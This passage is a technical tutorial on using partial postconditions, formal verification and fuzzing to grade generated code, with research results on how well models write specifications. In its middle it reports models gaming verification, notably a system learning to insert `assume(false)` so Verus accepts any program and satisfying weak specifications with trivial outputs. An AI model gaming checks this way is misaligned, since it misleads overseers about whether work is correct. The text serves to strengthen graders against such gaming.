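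Most fuzz tests don't compare outputs with a reference. Qian and colleagues read 1,068 tests from OSS-Fuzz and found that 63.9% relied only on crashes, and only 18.9% contained a check on the library's own behaviour. Anthropic and Theorem also built their no-crash proofs on OSS-Fuzz tests. If the 239 entry points they used resemble this sample, most of those proofs place no requirement on the library's results.

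Language models can suggest relations, but not reliably. In the experiment, models wrote 3,475 relations for ten libraries, and the researchers judged 77.3% of them applicable. When the models turned relations into fuzz tests, only about half of the tests were usable. Most of the others compiled but crashed far too often.

A wrong relation makes a correct program fail. For example, a test might require that changing the order of an XML element's attributes leaves the result unchanged, because their order has no meaning. But a correct XML library can write attributes in the order it read them, and a test that compares the output text would then report a bug that doesn't exist. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the method's perennial weakness, because people or tools often guess them. Somebody who knows the task should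 therefore read each relation before it becomes part of a grade. This takes much less time than reading an expected output for every generated input, because one relation applies to any number of inputs.

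## Adding a small postcondition

A postcondition applies to every input at once, and it doesn't have to determine the result completely. The postcondition "true" requires nothing and a functional specification fixes everything, but many useful conditions lie between them and take only a line or two. Here are two for `total_cents`:

```
Size condition:   if the result is Ok(t), then t is at least as large
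                  as every well-formed line.
Error condition:  the result is Err exactly when a line is malformed
                  or the sum does not fit in 64 bits.
```

Neither of them requires the result to be the sum.

### How a verifier uses a partial condition

In Verus, a verifier for Rust, these conditions follow the keyword `ensures`. Verus treats `lines` as an unknown list and tries to prove that the conditions hold wherever the function can return.

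In the early-return program, one of those places is `return Ok(0)`. There the verifier can assume only that the list has more than 1,000 lines. For the size condition to hold, 0 would have to be at least as large as every amount in every such list. A list of 1,001 lines of "1" is a counterexample, so the proof fails. The three hand-written tests missed this fault because nobody had thought to test a long list. The verifier covers the case without anyone having to think of it, because it follows the program's `if` to that return.

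Loops are harder because the verifier can't check an unknown number of passes one by one. It needs a loop invariant. For the size condition, this could be "`sum` is at least as large as every amount so far". The invariant holds before the loop because no amounts have been added yet. On each pass, `checked_add` adds an amount of zero or more without wrapping, so the new sum is no smaller than either the old sum or the new amount. When the loop ends, the invariant covers the whole list. With `wrapping_add`, the proof fails because the new sum can be smaller than the old one.

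A grader who doesn't want to attempt a proof can assert the same conditions in a fuzz test. The entry point for `total_cents` would then check the result instead of discarding it. This takes a few lines of code, but it covers only the inputs the fuzzer tries.

### What the two conditions rule out

The table gives an input that exposes each faulty version:

| Version | Size condition | Error condition |
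|---|---|---|
| Constant | fails on "250" | fails on "abc" |
| Error-swallowing | passes | fails on "abc" |
| Early-return | fails on 1,001 lines of "1" | fails on 1,001 lines of "abc" |
| Over-rejecting | passes | fails on "10000" |
| Largest-line | passes | passes |

The error condition alone rejects all four useless versions from earlier sections. The size condition is still needed because without it a program could check every line, report every error correctly and then return `Ok(0)`.

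The *largest-line program* meets both conditions:

```rust
fn total_cents(lines: &[&str]) -> Result<u64, String> {
    let mut sum: u64 = 0;
    let mut largest: u64 = 0;
    for line in lines {
        let cents = line.parse::<u64>()
            .map_err(|_| format!("bad line: {line}"))?;
        sum = sum.checked_add(cents)
            .ok_or("sum does not fit in 64 bits")?;
        largest = largest.max(cents);
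    }
    Ok(largest)
}
```

It returns `Ok(250)` for "100" and "250", even though it has to compute the right answer to check whether the sum fits. A program that returned the largest 64-bit number instead of `largest` would also pass. A single test that expects `Ok(350)` catches both, so a partial postcondition and a few tests work well together.

### A specification that the empty list meets

Models do find such gaps. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had models write programs with proofs that met them. The models saw only the formal specification, without a description in English. Task LC0033 was meant to ask for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. For the list 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123, the answer should be 0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123. The Lean specification had this condition, where `l` is the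 input:

```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

In words, the result is sorted, and a number x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs once in the result.

The model returned the empty list for every input and proved that this was correct. No number is in an empty list, so the left side of the "if and only if" is false for every x. Every number occurs zero times in an empty list, so the right side is false too. Two false statements are equivalent, and an empty list counts as sorted.

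The fault is that "occurs once in the result" is on the right-hand side. If a program leaves out a number, that number's count drops to 0, which makes the right side false, so the condition still holds. The condition therefore accepts any selection of numbers from the input that is in order and has no repeats. The example has six different numbers, so 2^6 = 64 results pass, but only one is correct.

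Moving the brackets doesn't help. If the count stood outside the "if and only if" but still applied to every x, each whole number would have to occur once in the result, which is impossible for a finite list. The repair is to require the count only of numbers that are in the result:

```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧
(∀ x, x ∈ result → result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

The empty list now fails for any non-empty input, because every number in the input must appear in the result.

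*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives a specification for a similar task that avoids counting. The result must be strictly increasing, contain only numbers from the input, and contain every number in the input. Without the last condition, the empty list would pass again.

The model's answer met the only requirement it was given, so calling it cheating would be unfair. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random solutions for each language and task source. About 9% of the specifications for these solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

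### From "true" to a full specification of sorting

Sorting shows how much each added condition achieves. The last column has the useless program's result for the list 3, 1, 2.

| Postcondition | Useless program that meets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | returns the empty list | (empty) |
| Same length as the input | returns the input unchanged | 3, 1, 2 |
| Sorted | returns the empty list | (empty) |
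| Sorted and same length | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sorted, same length, every number from the input | repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| Sorted and a permutation of the input | none | 1, 2, 3 |

A *permutation* of a list contains the same numbers, each the same number of times, in any order. Requiring only that the output be a permutation of the input is also weak, because a program that returns the input unchanged would pass. But a list of whole numbers has only one sorted arrangement, so requiring the output to be both sorted and a permutation of the input fully determines the result.

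Real specifications are sometimes as weak as the conditions near the top of the table. One task in the vericoding benchmark is to compute the convolution of two lists, a common operation in signal processing. Its Lean specification requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

### Decompressing returns the original

For a compression library, a natural postcondition is the *round-trip property*:

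```
decompress(compress(x)) = x    for every input x
```

This is a strong guarantee against losing data. But a library whose two functions return their input unchanged also meets it, without ever making a file smaller.

No lossless compressor could satisfy a postcondition requiring every compressed file to be shorter than the original. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share a compressed form, and no decompressor could restore both. A grader can instead set a maximum compressed size for a few files that should compress well, which amounts to adding tests.

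The round-trip property is a stronger check when one of the two functions is already trusted. With a trusted compressor, the property determines what the decompressor must return for every file the compressor can produce, but not for other files, such as damaged ones. A trusted decompressor helps less. The DEFLATE format, which zlib and gzip use, allows uncompressed blocks, so a compressor could merely wrap its input and still pass.

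*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) uses a fixed printing function to specify how to read a number from text. The parsing function must return the number that prints as exactly that text, or report a failure if there is none. For a compressor, the paper's specification requires the round trip, a fixed file format and the smallest possible number of tokens, the units that make up the compressed file. This rules out the identity function, but also any compressor that works well without reaching that minimum.

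### Testing how strong a postcondition is

People who write a postcondition can easily overlook a gap like the one in LC0033, so they should test the postcondition before using it in a grade. Checking that it accepts right outputs isn't enough because, as *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes, the postcondition "true" gets a perfect score on that test. *Spec-Harness* therefore also alters each right output in up to five ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the postcondition rejects. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to propose wrong outputs, such as results that are off by one. For "100" and "250", the size condition rejects `Ok(0)` but accepts `Ok(349)`.

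One can also run the postcondition on the results of faulty programs, much as extreme mutation uses faulty programs to judge tests. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, define a score for this:

```
score = faulty programs that violate the postcondition on some test input
        ÷ all faulty programs
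```

With suitable inputs, the size condition catches two of the five faulty versions of `total_cents`, and the error condition catches four. Together they still catch four, because neither catches the largest-line program.

These methods only work if somebody has already produced a revealing wrong answer. Aggarwal and colleagues search for one directly. They ask a model for simple, often trivial programs, such as one that returns an empty array, that meet a specification, and they run the verifier on each one. If any program verifies, they discard the specification. This would probably have caught LC0033. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, made 32 attempts per specification, and the project collected 579 programs that verified this way.

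They did the search because their system learned from its own verified programs, so one trivial success could spread. When they switched off the search and their other filters, the system learned to write `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes Verus accept any program, and soon used it everywhere. After they blocked that, it found other tricks, including trivial specifications.

If a trivial program passes verification, the postcondition is too weak. If the model finds no such program, the postcondition may be strong, or the model may have missed one.

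Henniger and colleagues can settle the question with a proof that the specification permits only one output for each input. With pre(x) for the precondition and q(x, o) for "output o is acceptable for input x", the requirement is:

```
if pre(x), q(x, o1) and q(x, o2), then o1 = o2
```

The two conditions for `total_cents` fail this test because they permit both `Ok(250)` and `Ok(350)` for the inputs "100" and "250". "Sorted and a permutation" passes it for whole numbers. Their tool also requires a proof that at least one acceptable output exists, which catches contradictory specifications. Neither proof shows that the specification describes the right task, since "the result is `Ok(0)`" permits exactly one output and so passes both.

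The precondition needs checking too. If it allows only lists of zeros, the constant program meets even the full specification of `total_cents`. An impossible precondition is worse, because every program then passes. *KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) detects these by adding the postcondition "false". If the verifier still accepts the program, no input satisfies the precondition.

KaPilot writes specifications for `unsafe` Rust functions. Its developers deliberately don't use mutation to judge these specifications, because they are interested only in panics and memory safety, and a changed result need not involve a panic or a memory-safety violation. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a specification that works well for it may still allow a useless program.

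Even for safety, specifications that passed the verifier were often inadequate. With GPT-5, KaPilot produced specifications that verified for 48 of 54 functions from Rust's standard library. The researchers compared these with specifications by human experts and judged 17 inadequate. One function returns a pointer with a new address. KaPilot's postcondition required only that the pointer not be null, whereas the experts' also required the address to be the requested one.

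### How well models write postconditions

Endres and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this, with models that are now old. They used 164 small Python problems and, for each, a median of 55 faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. When they asked GPT-4 for postconditions covering the whole task, 63% were correct, meaning the reference solution never violated them in the tests. The correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When they asked for simple postconditions covering only one aspect of it, 77% were correct, but these rejected only 52%.

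The researchers also sorted 900 of the simple postconditions by what they checked:

| What the postcondition checks | Example | Faulty programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Type of the result | it is a whole number | 27% |
| Bounds | it is at least 0 | 34% |
| Property of a container | it is longer than the input | 57% |
| Equality | its first item is twice the input | 89% |

A third of the postconditions combined several checks, so the differences between kinds of check are approximate. The size condition for `total_cents` is a bound, and bounds were among the weakest checks. Type checks were even weaker, but they appeared in 47% of the postconditions.

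Postconditions are harder to write for code from real projects. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses 420 functions from 121 Python and Java projects, with an average of more than 20 faulty versions of each. The faulty versions all fail the project's tests without throwing exceptions in normal use, so a crash check would miss most of them. A set of postconditions counts as complete if it accepts the original function and rejects every faulty version. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. For most of the five models tested, fewer than half of the correct sets were also complete.

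In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write full specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers turned each specification into a program and ran it on the site's tests and on inputs that contestants had written to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed for 77.8% of the problems, and those of other leading models passed for 51.1% to 57.8%. The models often failed to specify even problems they could write correct code for.

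Agarwal and colleagues illustrate a weak postcondition with a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. The postcondition requires the number to be at the returned position but doesn't require that position to be the leftmost. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a search for 20 can therefore return position 3 instead of 1, counting from 0, and still satisfy the postcondition. Such omissions are easy to miss in review. When a language model judged the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

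*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It tested Rocq specifications on correct outputs and on 1,640 wrong ones from mutated programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications passed for 28.05% of 164 problems and DeepSeek-V3.1's for 1.22%. But to pass, a specification needed a machine-checked proof for every correct output, and a model had to find those proofs. Even expert-written specifications passed that stage for only 30.49% of the problems, so the scores largely measure how well models find proofs.

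Every model-written specification that passed the tests on correct outputs also passed the tests on wrong outputs, which suggests that overly weak specifications were rare on these small problems. This evidence is limited because a specification failed a wrong-output test only if the model could prove that the specification accepted the wrong output.

### Who should write it

A model that derives a postcondition or a test from finished code may copy the code's faults. KaPilot therefore gives the model the documentation but not the function's body. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a model turns the request into a "minimal but useful" specification and checks it for missed requirements. The model then writes the code but can't change the specification.

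The rules that *AuXSpec* (2026) gives its model are also good advice for people. One rule is that a postcondition should state both what kind of object the result must be and what distinguishes the right result from others of that kind. The size and error conditions for `total_cents` lack the second part. Another rule is to avoid operations that return a default where they have no proper answer. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 250 is 0. A size condition written as `t - amount ≥ 0` would therefore be true for every t, and the constant program would meet it.

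Whoever writes the error condition also has to define "malformed". Rust's `parse` accepts "+250" and "007", and the request may not specify whether those are valid amounts. Both would be malformed under the rule Henniger and colleagues use for reading numbers, because printing a number never produces either string. The person who wants the program should decide this, and can do so without reading the code.

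### When the full specification is worth the effort

For `total_cents`, the small postcondition saves little work. The error condition mentions the sum, so the specification has to define it. After that, the postcondition "t is the sum" is shorter than the size condition and makes it unnecessary.

The proof is also hardly any harder. To show that the program reports an overflow exactly when there is one, the verifier needs the invariant that `sum` equals the total of the lines so far. At the end of the loop, this invariant also proves that the result is right. An author who wants to avoid defining the sum could use a weaker error condition that requires `Err` for a malformed line and `Ok` for a list of at most a billion valid amounts, none above a billion. This condition still rejects all four original useless versions.

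In other programs, a partial condition saves a lot. Henniger and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 implement and prove three programs from full specifications: a Sudoku solver, the compressor and an interpreter for a small language. This cost about $360. Two thirds of that went to the compressor, mostly to prove that no shorter sequence of tokens exists. A user who only wants their files back could settle for the round-trip property and a few size tests.

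Bursuc and colleagues point out that more postconditions generally mean more to prove. The verifier can also fail to prove a postcondition that is true. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) warns that a plausible postcondition may be unprovable if the loop invariants don't provide the facts needed to prove it. A failed proof therefore doesn't always mean the program is wrong, and a grader who assumes it does will reject some good programs.

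Current models have made full specifications much cheaper. GPT-6 Astra completed the same three programs in 33 minutes for about $47. Its first versions had 335 lines of code and 949 lines of proof, which nobody needed to read. But the specifications had 317 lines, nearly as many as the code. A person still has to check that they describe the right task, which is much easier with a condition of one or two lines.

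Even these full specifications left out properties that users care about. GPT-6 Astra's first Sudoku solver was still running after 15 minutes on puzzles that Claude's solver finished in under a second. Astra's first compressor ran out of stack memory and crashed on a 4 MB text. Dafny had verified both programs, but the specifications set no limit on running time, and the proofs assumed there would be enough memory.
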